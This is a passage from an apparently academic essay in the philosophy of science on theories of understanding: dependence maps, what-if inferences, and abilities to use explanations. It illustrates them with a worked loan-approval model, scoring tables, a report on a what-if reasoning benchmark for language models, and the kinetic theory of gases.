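Michael Strevens has a mixed view that takes this into account. He thinks we do grasp logical relations, but that the right sort of deductive argument represents a causal process. A person who sees why the conclusion of such an argument must follow therefore also sees how the cause produces the effect. Presumably deriving the shadow from the pole is the right sort of argument and the reverse isn't. Strevens keeps Hempel's arguments but uses facts about causes to choose among them, so he is closer to the externalists than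 he first appears.

The loan model can be reversed in the same way. Someone who knows that an applicant has a margin of 14 and a debt of 18 can work out that her income is 14 + 36 = 50, but nobody would say that she earns 50 because her margin is 14. A test question that asks for the income shows whether the person answering can do the algebra, but not whether they know which of these quantities depends on which.

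Externalists can accept that people think in sentences and make inferences. Greco distinguishes the object of understanding, such as a dependence in the world, from its vehicle, which may be a series of sentences that a person reasons through. Some philosophers think that a person can also grasp a dependence directly, by handling the thing. An applicant who moves a slider for debt on the lender's website and watches the decision change might learn how the decision depends on debt without reading any explanation.

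### Drawing the dependence

Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, draws dependence relations on what the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues call a causal map. Each point on the map stands for something that can vary, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second depends on the first. His map of the spilled coffee has points for the position of the woman's knee, the time of day, the music in the shop, the colour of the cup and the spill. Only the knee has an arrow to the spill. A map of the United States House of Representatives would need many more points and arrows to show how bills become laws, who may speak and how committees form. Grimm concludes that understanding why one thing happened and understanding a whole subject differ only in degree.

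Here is the map of the loan model.

```
income -------+
              +---> margin -------+
debt ---------+                   +---> decision
                                  |
years in job ---------------------+
```

The lender's one-sentence explanation, which mentions only the debt, supports a much smaller map.

```
debt ---> decision
```

The small map is correct, since the decision does depend on the debt. But it leaves out income and the margin, so it can't show that debt and income have opposite effects on the decision. Many readers would use common sense to add an arrow from income. They would then understand more than the lender told them, and a tester who credited all of that understanding to the explanation would overrate the explanation.

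### Following a change through the map

Grimm thinks understanding takes more than having an accurate map. A person might accept every arrow on an expert's authority, as she might accept a diagram of a nuclear reactor. He calls these maps "mobile" because each point can take different values and a change at one point spreads to others. To understand what the map represents, a person must be able to follow such changes in her mind and anticipate what else will change and what will stay the same.

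Grasping that one thing depends on another differs from merely accepting that it does, much as seeing that 2 + 2 must equal 4 differs from taking an adult's word for it. Pritchard's son might only accept that faulty wiring burned the house down and repeat it to his friends. Or he might see that if the wires had been sound, the house would still be standing. Grimm says that in the second case the boy has some understanding, though much less than the fire chief.

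Grimm suspects that nobody can believe such an explanation without seeing what depends on what. If the boy doesn't see that sound wires would have made a difference, he probably doesn't believe that the house burned down *because* of the wires, only that whatever the fire chief said is true. This seems plausible to me only for very simple cases, and such cases prove little. In the loan example, the lender already states that a lower debt would have led to approval, so a reader can repeat this without understanding anything.

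### Dellsén's dependency models

In *Beyond Explanation*, Finnur Dellsén uses the idea of a map to define understanding. A person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its dependence relations. Getting a dependence wrong makes the model less accurate, and leaving one out makes it less comprehensive. The more accurate and comprehensive the model is, the better she understands the phenomenon. These two qualities can conflict, and according to Dellsén, simplified scientific models can improve our understanding because it is sometimes worth giving up a little of one quality for a lot of the other.

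How good the model must be depends on the context. Grimm guesses that someone whose model is 40 per cent right might count as understanding a subject at a cocktail party but not in an exam.

Dellsén's definition doesn't mention explanation, and he thinks that a person can come to understand something better without learning an explanation of it. One of his examples is Galileo's argument that heavy things don't fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster. It can't do both, so heavy things don't fall faster. From this argument we learn that a falling body's acceleration doesn't depend on its weight, but not what it does depend on. Dellsén still counts this as a modest gain in understanding, because it settles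 whether one thing depends on another.

Khalifa replies that Galileo's argument is valuable because it eliminates some possible explanations. But he counts this only as "proto-understanding", because he thinks even minimal understanding requires a roughly correct explanation, which the argument doesn't supply. Dellsén objects that most people think we do gain some understanding from the argument, and that we gain it even if we aren't comparing any explanations.

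A second example is the constant of about 1/137 that fixes the strength of electromagnetic forces. Physicists have measured it, but nobody has explained why it has that value, and there may be no explanation. If there is none, a physicist who discovers this understands electromagnetism better than one who is still looking for the reason. In a third example, Niels Bohr proposed that electrons circle the nucleus only at certain fixed distances, which explained why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. Bohr assumed the fixed distances without explaining them, yet people say that he improved our understanding of the atom. Dellsén can agree, because Bohr's model showed how the light depends on the atom.

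Dellsén admits that a defender of explanation could dispute any of these examples. His point about missing arrows is most persuasive when applied to the loan model. An auditor who establishes that an applicant's postcode has no effect on the decision has not explained any refusal, but she surely understands the model better than a colleague who has never looked into it. Learning that the model also ignores shoe size would add almost nothing. Dellsén says that an independence matters only if the context makes it relevant, and postcodes are relevant here because some lenders have taken them into account.

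### Wilkenfeld's manipulable representations

While Dellsén asks how well a person's model matches the world, Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, asks what she could do with it. He starts from the observation that understanding a thing is related to being able to manipulate it. But understanding is mental, so to understand a star, an astronomer needs a representation of it that she could manipulate in her mind in useful ways. She doesn't need to be able to move the star itself. The representation's practical effects determine whether it gives her understanding.

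*Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023) goes further by dropping the requirement that the representation be accurate. It holds that a person understands if she can manipulate her representation to serve whatever interests matter in the context.

A reader might guess that the model rejects anyone with a debt above 15. If she is the applicant, and her income and job stay the same, she can conclude from this guess that she should pay off 3 and apply again. On the usability view, she seems to understand the model well enough for her purposes. On Dellsén's view, she understands very little of it, because she has identified only one thing the decision depends on. An auditor with the same guess would fail to understand the model on either view, since the guess would mislead him about most other applicants.

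The usability view fits the applicant's situation well, but it implies that a pay cut could end her understanding of how the model treats her debt. If her income fell to 45 before she reapplied, relying on the same guess would lose her the loan (45 − 30 = 15). It is more natural to say that she never understood how the model treats her debt. Accuracy explains why a representation stays useful when circumstances change, which is a good reason to keep accuracy in the account.

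### Eliciting a map and scoring it

The most direct test of the dependence view is to find out what map a person has and compare it with the true one. The simplest method is to ask her to draw hers. A tester gives her cards with the names of the factors and asks her to arrange them and add arrows. The cards give hints, because a reader who had never thought about time in the job will start to wonder about it when she sees the card. Including some irrelevant factors, such as the applicant's postcode, reduces this problem and also shows whether she knows what the decision doesn't depend on. A blank sheet of paper gives no hints, but a missing factor may mean only that she forgot to write it down.

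A tester can also ask about each pair of factors separately: "If the debt changed and nothing else was altered directly, could the margin change?" Each pair needs two questions, one for each direction, so five factors require 20 questions and ten require 90. This is tedious, but it is the best way to catch someone who has an arrow backwards. Or the tester can interview her about how the model works, then turn every statement of the form "this happens because of that" into an arrow. That suits people who dislike diagrams, though two people coding the same interview may draw different maps.

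Dellsén's two criteria suggest a scoring method, though he doesn't propose one himself. The tester counts how many of the true arrows the person drew, to measure comprehensiveness, and how many false ones, to measure inaccuracy. Both counts are necessary because someone who draws an arrow from everything to everything will include all the true ones.

Even with this simple method, the tester must decide how detailed the map should be. Suppose the reader draws only an arrow from debt to decision. The full map of the loan model has four arrows, and hers isn't among them, so she scores zero out of four and has added a false one. If the tester leaves out the margin and asks only which factors affect the decision, there are three true arrows and she has drawn one of them. The second way of marking seems fairer, since she was right that the decision depends on the debt.

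The table shows four readers' scores calculated this way, with postcode included as an irrelevant factor. It also shows their predictions for an applicant with an income of 80, a debt of 40 and five years in the job, whom the model refuses (80 − 80 = 0).

| What the reader believes | True arrows (of 3) | False arrows | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 15 means refusal | 1 | 0 | refuse |
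| Income minus twice the debt must be at least 20 | 2 | 0 | refuse |
| All four factors matter somehow | 3 | 1 | none |
| Income minus debt must be at least 35, with two years in the job | 3 | 0 | approve |

The last reader makes the only wrong prediction, even though she has a perfect map of what the decision depends on. She also knows that debt counts against an applicant, but she thinks each unit of debt cancels one unit of income, when it cancels two. Her rule still fits everything the lender told our applicant, because 50 − 18 = 32 falls short of 35 and 50 − 15 = 35 reaches it.

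Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, raise this problem for Dellsén. Their example is a standard pair of equations for predator and prey numbers, such as those of lynx and hares. A map can correctly show that each population's growth depends on the other species, but it won't show the cycle that the equations describe, in which a rise in hares is followed by a rise in lynx. Such a map could be fully accurate and comprehensive by Dellsén's criteria and still give only a layperson's understanding. Linnemann and Michels propose that we also judge a map by how much of the information in the best scientific models it preserves. Similarly, a tester can ask how much one thing depends on another, as well as whether it does. If the tester asked the last reader how much extra income would make up for one more unit of debt, she would say one unit, which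 would reveal her mistake.

Linnemann and Michels also think that a scientist should know the limits of her model. Someone who counts the fish in a lake with a wide-meshed net should realize that her figures can't include fish small enough to swim through the net. Arrows drawn between fish and lake wouldn't show this limit. Similarly, two readers of the lender's simplified rule could draw identical maps even if only one of them knew that the rule was a simplification. The tester would have to ask about that separately.

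All of these scores require the true map to mark against. The lender can look it up. A large AI system may have no agreed map, and a tester who uses an expert's map instead is measuring how closely people agree with the expert.

### Does "grasping" explain anything?

An obvious objection to the dependence view is that "grasping" only renames what we wanted explained. If understanding the loan model means grasping what the decision depends on, we still need to know what grasping that involves. Dellsén admits that he uses the word as a placeholder for whatever relation holds between a mind and a model, and Linnemann and Michels also leave the question open. Dellsén's definition therefore explains much more about what makes a model good than about what it takes to have one in mind.

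Grimm notes that we can grasp a baseball by taking hold of it, or a lever by working it and seeing what else moves. He thinks mental grasping is like working the lever, in that it is the ability to anticipate how a change in one part of a system would affect the others. This makes "grasping" more than a synonym for "understanding", because it implies that two people who accept the same map of a system can differ in a way that a tester could observe.

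Emily Sullivan agrees with Khalifa that the ability Grimm describes is nothing special, because ordinary knowledge already involves keeping track of changes. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, I must be able to tell when it isn't. They may well be right, but their point is about whether grasping is a kind of knowledge, and it doesn't challenge Grimm's description of the ability.

The map still matters once we have the ability, because it explains why some people's correct answers extend to new cases. Imagine a clerk who has memorized the outcomes of five hundred applications. He can answer many questions about how changing the debt would change the decision by recalling two cases that differ only in debt. But he can't deal with an applicant unlike any on his list, and the natural explanation is that he has no idea how the decision depends on income and debt. How the mind stores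 and uses such a map is a question for psychologists, and on that question the objection is correct that "grasping" is only a name.

A tester who collects someone's map should also ask her to use it. Suppose she has drawn the loan model correctly and written the rule beside it, and the tester asks what would happen if the applicant reduced her debt from 18 to 16. She should be able to answer that the margin would rise from 14 to 18 and that the model would still refuse the loan. Someone who had memorized the diagram and the rule without understanding either could reproduce both but be unable to answer the question.

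## Understanding as answering what-if questions

If Grimm is right, a person who grasps how one thing depends on another can anticipate how changing the first would affect the second. James Woodward had already built a theory of explanation around what-if questions, which ask what would happen, or would have happened, if some condition were different. On his account, we explain an outcome by showing how it would have changed if someone had intervened on its causes. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski later used the same questions to say what understanding is, and their account is close to a set of instructions for testing it.

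### Interventions and invariance

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the height of a plant as an example. Suppose the height depends on water and fertilizer like this:

height = a × water + b × fertilizer + error

Here a and b are fixed numbers, and the error covers unknown influences. To explain why a plant grew to a certain height, we say how much water and fertilizer it received and show that the height follows from the formula. This resembles Hempel's account, but Hempel wanted the formula to be a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward require only that the formula would still have given roughly the right height if someone had changed the water or the fertilizer by some amount. The formula may not fit many other plants.

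The change has to be an intervention, meaning it affects the outcome only through the cause in question. If a gardener gives a plant extra water with a high-pressure hose, the pressure may damage the plant and so affect its height separately from the amount of water. The plant's poor growth then doesn't show that the formula was wrong about water.

Suppose our loan applicant moves to a better-paid job and uses the money to reduce her debt to 15. The model refuses her again, because she has not held the new job for two years. This doesn't contradict the lender's claim that the model would have approved her at 15, because changing jobs also changed her time in the job, which the decision depends on. An auditor who submits a trial application with only the debt changed does intervene on the debt. Comparing past applicants would be less reliable, since people with large debts may also have different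 incomes.

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) proposes replacing the idea of a law with that of invariance. A generalization is invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Unlike being a law, invariance comes in degrees, and an invariant generalization can have exceptions. But it has to hold under at least some interventions that would alter the outcome. Suppose a man named Jones takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Men who take the pills never become pregnant, but taking Jones off them would have made no difference, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. Similarly, the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the pole's height, because changing the shadow's length doesn't change the height.

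### How deep an explanation goes

"The car accelerated because Mary pressed the pedal" is a shallower explanation than Newton's explanation of the tides. Hitchcock and Woodward measure an explanation's depth by the range of changes under which its generalization still holds. According to Galileo's law of free fall, the distance in metres is 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds, so a stone dropped from 19.6 metres lands after two seconds. The law also gives the time for other heights, but it fails on Mars, where the same drop takes just over three seconds. Newton's laws work in both places because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables. Hitchcock and Woodward think that turning a background condition into a variable in this way is perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

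We can deepen the explanation of the loan refusal in the same way. "The model refuses anyone with a debt above 15" leaves out income. "The model approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 20" adds income but still leaves out time in the job, which only the full rule includes.

A deep generalization need not apply to many things. Suppose everyone in a small town earns 50 and has held the same job for years. The rule about debts above 15 would correctly describe every decision the lender had made there, but it would fail as soon as someone with a debt of 18 got a rise to 56. Hitchcock and Woodward compare a neural circuit found in both snails and humans with one found in a single species of snail. Generalizations about the first circuit apply to more animals, but those about the second may hold under just as wide a range of changes.

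The range also has to have no gaps near the actual case. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a rigged version of Galileo's law that is correct at a few chosen heights and wrong at every height in between. They compare it to a broken watch, which gives the right time twice a day, and conclude that the rigged law explains nothing. They suggest that an explanatory generalization should hold for every change within some neighbourhood of the actual values.

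One objection to this measure is that it seems to favour detail too much. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, points out that if the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, a low-level explanation will always beat a high-level one. An engineer's description of every circuit in the lender's computer would let us answer every what-if question the rule answers, and also work out what would have happened if a particular chip had failed. Yet hardly anyone would call it a better explanation of the refusal than the rule.

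Imbert (2013) objects that an account can score higher on the measure by including irrelevant facts. The applicant's five years in her job may be an example. Including time in the job makes the generalization hold over more changes, but the model would have refused her however long she had worked there. Imbert allows that a less explanatory account may still be worth having if it helps us control a system. That seems right here, because an applicant who is about to change jobs needs to know about the two-year requirement, even though it did not affect her refusal.

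These objections suggest that the range of changes is only one thing that makes an explanation good. In *Dissecting explanatory power* (2010), Ylikoski and Kuorikoski distinguish five dimensions. Non-sensitivity is how much the background conditions can change before the explanation fails, and is closest to Hitchcock and Woodward's idea of depth. Precision is how exactly the explanation specifies the outcome, such as a margin of 14 rather than just a refusal. Factual accuracy is how much of the explanation is true. Degree of integration is how well it connects with the rest of what we know, such as how lenders judge risk. Cognitive salience is how easily people can follow and use the explanation. Knowles and Saatsi, in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, describe this as making information "easier to grasp and reason with".

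Ylikoski and Kuorikoski stress that these dimensions often conflict. The engineer's description of the circuits is more precise but far less cognitively salient, which would explain why we don't prefer it. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, later proposed just two dimensions, one for how an explanation relates to reality and one for how it relates to the people who use it. A reader's test score depends on both. She may do badly because the explanation was false, or because it was true but she couldn't work with it.

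### From explanation to understanding

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski argue in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* that understanding something consists in being able to draw correct what-if inferences about it. Someone who understands the loan model, for example, can say how it would have treated our applicant if her debt had been smaller, how it would respond if she got a pay rise, and what she could do to get the loan. A good mental map may be necessary for drawing these inferences, but understanding doesn't consist in having one. They point out that we look at the inferences somebody makes to judge both whether she understands and whether her mental map is right.

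They think that every explanation answers a question that contains a contrast, such as why the model refused the applicant *rather than* approving her. The contrast can affect the answer. Suppose the model approved her last year, when she had the same debt and an income of 60 (60 − 36 = 24). If we ask why it refused her this year rather than approving her again, the answer is that her income fell. Her debt is no longer a good answer, because it was the same both times. A tester who asks "why did the model refuse her?" without giving a contrast may therefore mark down a reader who assumed a different contrast from the tester's.

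On this account, how much a person understands depends on how many correct inferences she can make and how precise they are. Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adds that the questions she can answer should be diverse. We can't simply count the questions, because there is no end to those about debt alone (what if it were 17, or 17.5, or 17.25?). Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that the more important inferences are those that matter for theory or practice, but somebody then has to decide which ones those are.

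Christoph Kelp objects to the idea that understanding requires drawing inferences. In a thought experiment described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines someone who knows everything, including what follows from what, but never infers or predicts anything. Kelp thinks this person understands everything. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could agree, provided she would answer correctly if she tried, since they require only the ability to answer correctly. If she couldn't answer even when she tried, it is much less clear that she understands, though nobody could find out by testing her.

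### How the range of questions decides the score

A shortcut is a simpler rule that gives the right answers in some cases without reflecting what the answers depend on. "Refuse above a debt of 15" is a shortcut for the loan model. For an applicant with an income of 50 and long enough in her job, it gives the right answer to every question about debt, since 50 minus twice the debt is at least 20 exactly when the debt is 15 or less. But it wrongly refuses an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 25. It also wrongly approves one with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, since 30 minus twice 10 is less than 20.

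Suppose a tester asks about every whole-number debt from 1 to 30 at each of five incomes, always with five years in the job. One reader uses the shortcut. Another believes, like the reader with the perfect map in the previous section, that income minus debt must be at least 35. The table shows how many questions each reader would get right.

| Income | Highest debt the model approves | "Refuse above 15" | "Income minus debt at least 35" |
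|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 20 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| 40 | 10 | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| 50 | 15 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 60 | 20 | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| 80 | 30 | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All | | 115 of 150 | 135 of 150 |

If the tester asks only about an income of 50, both readers get full marks, and so does anyone who knows the true rule. That test measures whether a reader knows the debt limit at our applicant's income. If the tester uses all five incomes, the first reader scores 77 per cent and the second 90 per cent. To expose the shortcut fully, the tester would have to ask only the 35 questions on which it disagrees with the model, and the first reader would then score zero.

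If the applicant's income and job are going to stay the same, the debt limit at 50 is what she needs to know, and the narrow test measures her understanding for that purpose. But her full marks shouldn't be reported as evidence that she understands the model. Even the 150 questions don't include a change in time in the job, so a reader who knew nothing about the two-year requirement could get them all right.

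### The grasp-ability test

Kim made an early proposal to judge explanations of AI systems this way. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, starts from the difference between a correct explanation and a good one. If a small boy asks why his brother has Down's syndrome and a researcher hands him a scientific paper about chromosomes, the explanation is correct but useless to him. On the other hand, if usefulness to the audience were all that mattered, a company could "explain" its diagnostic system by hypnotizing doctors into trusting it. Kim therefore says that an explanation of the form "x because y" is good to the extent that it enables its audience to understand, and sets three conditions on understanding:

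1. The person can answer what-if questions that are relevant in the context.
2. The explanation is reasonably accurate about how the AI system works, though it need not be strictly true.
3. The person doesn't get the answers right by luck.

In one of Kim's examples, an image classifier labels a red bird as a cardinal. The explanation is that a scarlet tanager looks similar but has black wings, which this bird lacks. The tester asks what would happen if the bird had black wings and offers three answers: it would be more likely to be a cardinal, less likely to be a cardinal, or more likely to be a scarlet tanager. Kim counts only the second as correct. But the third seems just as good given the explanation, and a reader who understood perfectly might well choose it.

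In Kim's other example, an automated system rejects an imaginary Black mortgage applicant. The bank submits ten fake applications with equal qualifications, five from white applicants and five from Black applicants. The system accepts all five white applicants but only two Black ones. The bank then discovers that the system learned to associate African American names with poor postcodes, and poor postcodes with failure to repay. According to Kim, the explanation is good only if the applicant confidently answers that a whiter-sounding name would have improved her chances.

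But in Kim's story she had already accused the bank of racial discrimination, so she would have given the same answer before hearing any explanation. A tester could ask the question both before and after the explanation, or ask one that depends on the explanation's details. For example, the tester could ask whether her name would have mattered if people with similar names had mostly lived in rich areas when the system was learning. Someone who only suspected prejudice would have no particular reason to say no.

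Kim suggests ruling out luck by asking variations of the same question or several different questions. This works against guessing, but not against a reader who relies on a shortcut. She could answer a hundred variations of the question about debt at an income of 50 correctly and consistently, and she would score highly on Kim's test. Only a different sort of question, such as one about income, would reveal the shortcut. Later counterfactual simulation studies, in which people predict how altering an input would change an AI system's output, have the same problem.

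Kim also proposes that regulators set a minimum score for each field in which companies use AI. Such a minimum would be of little use unless regulators also fixed the range of questions, because companies could raise their scores by asking easier ones.

### Explanations that are not causal

Some explanations don't seem to involve interventions at all. Hitchcock and Woodward mention the argument that the stability of the planets' orbits depends on the number of dimensions of space and time. We can work out what would happen with five dimensions, but it makes little sense to imagine someone intervening to add a dimension. They suggest that all explanations answer what-if questions, but only causal explanations answer questions about interventions.

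This fits some mathematical explanations well. A good proof that the square root of 2 is irrational (not a ratio of whole numbers) also shows what happens if we replace 2 with another number. The result still holds for 3 and 5 but not for 4, whose square root is 2. Similarly, a reader of the lender's rule can say that the applicant's margin would have been 18 with a debt of 16, although the margin follows from the debt by arithmetic. Emmerson goes further, arguing that non-causal explanations in metaphysics also have depth, measured by the range of changes under which a generalization still holds.

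Interventions explained why the flagpole accounts for its shadow and not the reverse. If we give them up, however, we need some other way to tell which of two things depends on the other. This hardly matters for most tests of AI explanations, since a tester can change a model's inputs and see what happens.

### Answers read off a table

The lender could give a clerk a printed table of decisions for every whole-number income and debt from 0 to 100 and every whole number of years in the job from 0 to 40. With this table of 418,241 rows, the clerk could correctly answer any what-if question about these applicants. But he doesn't seem to understand the model, so correct what-if answers may not be enough for understanding.

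Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can't just reply that the table supplies the answers, because they think a person can understand something together with an external aid. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counters are moved around a checkerboard until enough of each counter's neighbours are of its own kind. Even if the required share is low, say a third, the two kinds usually end up in separate areas. Few people could work that out in their heads. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that in such a case the scientist and the model understand as a pair.

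But they also distinguish using a simulation from understanding how it works. Someone may get correct results from software that other people wrote without being able to infer what would happen if parts of it were changed, or where it stops applying. The clerk is in this position. If the lender raised the required margin from 20 to 25, someone who knew the rule could say at once that an applicant with an income of 50 must now have a debt of 12.5 or less, while the clerk would need a new table.

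Still, this reply doesn't solve the problem, because the lender could print a larger table that also covered different margins. For any finite list of questions, some table contains all the answers. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could accept that the clerk with his table understands whatever he can answer questions about, but many people will find that hard to believe. In practice, a tester can follow their suggestion and compare what a person can infer with and without an aid, which would show that the clerk can only guess without his table.

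### Questions with no single right answer

If understanding is measured by correct answers, it is hard to see how a question like "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" could test it. One person might answer that the mobile internet would have spread more slowly, and another that people would have carried different devices. Both answers are reasonable, and nobody can check whether either is correct.

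Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, built a benchmark of 220 what-if questions, called WhatIfBench, and tested six language models on it. The questions cover science and technology, history and society, or both, and come from public sources such as Quora and a forum for alternate history. Since the questions have no official answers, the researchers score the reasoning as well as the answer.

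Another language model, GPT-5.4, scores the reasoning by breaking each answer into separate claims and identifying the causal links between them. It then judges whether the answer explicitly supports each link, and the process score is the percentage of links that are supported. An answer that supports 12 of its 20 causal links would score 60. GPT-5.4 also gives the answer as a whole marks from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two parts, each on a scale up to 100.

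One question is what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. A model answered that the military benefit would have been modest and the social effects much larger. This sensible-sounding answer scored only 5 out of 10 overall. Its lowest mark on any criterion was a 3, because it never described an earlier change that could have led the armed forces to accept women in combat.

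GPT-5.5 had the highest final score of the six models, 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The lowest score was 52.0. Among the weaker answers, the most common fault for every model was a causal link that the text didn't support or a missing step between events. On IfQA, a benchmark whose what-if questions have fixed answers, the same models scored between 90 and 93. Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA but fifth on WhatIfBench. We can't compare the scores directly because the marking differs so much, but the change in ranking suggests that giving the right answer and setting out the reasoning are at least partly separate abilities.

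The scoring appears to be fairly reliable. GPT-5.4's final scores correlated at 0.83 with those of human judges, whose scores correlated at 0.94 with one another. The ranking did not change when a model from a different company replaced GPT-5.4. An answer that only restated the question scored about 6.

It is less clear that the process score measures understanding. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it shows whether an answer supports its own causal claims, not whether those claims are true. An answer with a detailed but completely mistaken chain of causes could get full marks for process, and would lose marks only if the mistake lowered its scores on the other criteria. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account, by contrast, requires the inferences to be correct. The process score can also be unfair to people who leave out obvious steps, because the judge may not fill them in. Grimm's latecomer,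 who explained himself with the single word "traffic", would have scored zero for process.

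## Understanding as the ability to use an explanation or a theory

Besides answering what-if questions, people can restate an explanation or use it to find the reason for something else. Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is so consists in having a set of such abilities. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks similarly hold that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can work with the theory that explains it.

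### Hills's six abilities

Hills argued in 2016 that a person who understands why something is so has "cognitive control" over the reason for it. *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (Morita, 2024) quotes her conditions for this control. The person must believe the fact and the correct reason for it, and in the right sort of circumstances she must also be able to do six things. The table applies them to Hills's example of giving to charity, where the reason is that we owe help to the very needy, and to the loan refusal, where the reason is that the debt was too high for the income. It adds the flooded neighbour and the extra loan applicants as similar cases.

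| Ability | Giving to charity | The loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow someone else's explanation | She follows a friend's argument about what we owe the very needy | She follows the lender's explanation |
| 2. Explain it in her own words | "People in desperate need have a claim on us" | "She owed too much for what she earns" |
| 3. Draw the conclusion from the reason | We owe the very needy help, so it is right to give | Her debt of 18 is too high for an income of 50, so the model refuses |
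| 4. Do the same in a similar case | We owe help to a neighbour whose house has flooded, so it is right to take him in | A debt of 15 is too high for an income of 40, so the model refuses |
| 5. Given the fact, supply the reason | Asked why it is right to give, she says that we owe the very needy help | Asked why the model refused, she says that the debt was too high for the income |
| 6. Do the same in a similar case | Asked why it is right to take in the neighbour, she says that we owe him help | Told that the model refused someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 25, she finds the reason (60 − 50 = 10) |

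Someone who accepts the charity argument only on a friend's word can give the reason when asked, and can probably reword it. But she may not know what to think about a new case, such as a neighbour whose house floods. The fourth and sixth abilities are therefore the hardest to imitate by repeating what someone else said.

How much those two abilities demand depends on which cases count as similar. A reader who uses the shortcut about debts above 15 can deal with cases that differ from our applicant's only in debt, but not reliably with cases that also differ in income. An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one year in the job is harder to classify. The model refuses him too, but for a reason that had nothing to do with our applicant's refusal. It therefore seems unfair to say that a reader who misclassifies him doesn't understand her refusal.

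The list may also require too much skill at putting reasons into words. Suppose an adviser can always spot which applications will fail and can adjust a failing one until it passes, but goes blank when asked for a reason. She lacks the second ability and has trouble with the fifth and sixth. Hills could reply that nerves make these the wrong circumstances for judging her abilities. But if the adviser goes blank even when she is relaxed, Hills has to say that the adviser doesn't understand the refusals, although she can do more about them than many people who explain them well.

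In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that Hills's conception of moral understanding is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-personal experience. For instance, someone who has gone hungry may understand why it is right to give in a way that someone who has never gone hungry does not, even if the second person has all six abilities. Sliwa also thinks of moral understanding as an ability, but she defines it as the ability to know right from wrong, so she sees no need to separate it from moral knowledge. Her objection about experience matters much less for the loan model, since people can see how the rule works without having been refused a loan.

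### Intelligible theories

Hills's abilities concern one fact and the reason for it. Scientists usually explain a fact with a theory that covers many others, and they need more than a written statement of the theory to understand those facts. De Regt and Dieks proposed in 2005 that the theory must also be intelligible to the people who use it. De Regt later turned this into a criterion, which *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates: scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is free of contradictions.

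De Regt defines a theory's intelligibility as the value that scientists attribute to the cluster of qualities that make the theory easier to use. One such quality is that people can visualize what the theory describes. Under this definition, a theory can have these qualities in only some of its representations, such as a diagram or a particular way of writing the equations.

Scientists need intelligible theories because applying a theory takes judgement. To explain why a particular bridge sways, an engineer has to build a model of the bridge, and she can't derive from the laws of mechanics which details she may leave out. She has to judge whether she can ignore the handrails or treat the deck as a single stiff beam. De Regt argues that she can make such judgements well only if she can work with the theory. He concludes that understanding depends on how well the theory's qualities match the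 user's skills.

He also proposes a test. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations. Passing the test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, so a scientist who fails it might still show in another way that she can use the theory.

### Why heating a gas raises its pressure

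De Regt and Dieks illustrate the test with a gas in a closed container. According to the kinetic theory, a gas consists of a huge number of freely moving molecules. Each molecule that hits a wall gives it a tiny push, and the pressure is the combined effect of these pushes. Heating the gas makes the molecules move faster. They then hit the walls harder and, because they take less time to cross the container, more often, so the pressure rises.

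Someone who can reason like this can also work out other cases. If a piston squeezes the gas into half the space, the molecules travel a shorter distance between hits, and the pressure rises. If some of the gas leaks out, fewer molecules hit the walls, and the pressure falls.

A calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a molecule of mass *m* moves at speed *v* straight back and forth between two walls a distance *L* apart. Each time it bounces off the right-hand wall, its momentum changes by 2*mv*. It has to travel 2*L* before it hits that wall again, which takes a time of 2*L*/*v*. The average force on the wall is the change in momentum divided by the time between hits:

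force = 2*mv* ÷ (2*L*/*v*) = *mv*²/*L*

Pressure depends on the square of the speed because a faster molecule hits both harder and more often, which are the two effects in the verbal explanation. Temperature, measured from absolute zero, is proportional to the average of *v*². If we heat the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin (27 to 327 degrees Celsius), the typical speed rises by a factor of about 1.41. The molecules hit about 1.41 times as hard and 1.41 times as often, so the pressure doubles.

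But qualitative reasoning can't settle every question. Argon atoms are about ten times as heavy as helium atoms. If we put equal numbers of each in identical containers at the same temperature, the argon atoms hit the walls harder, but they move more slowly and so hit less often. The mental picture alone doesn't show which effect is larger. The calculation shows that they cancel, because the average of *mv*² is the same for both gases.

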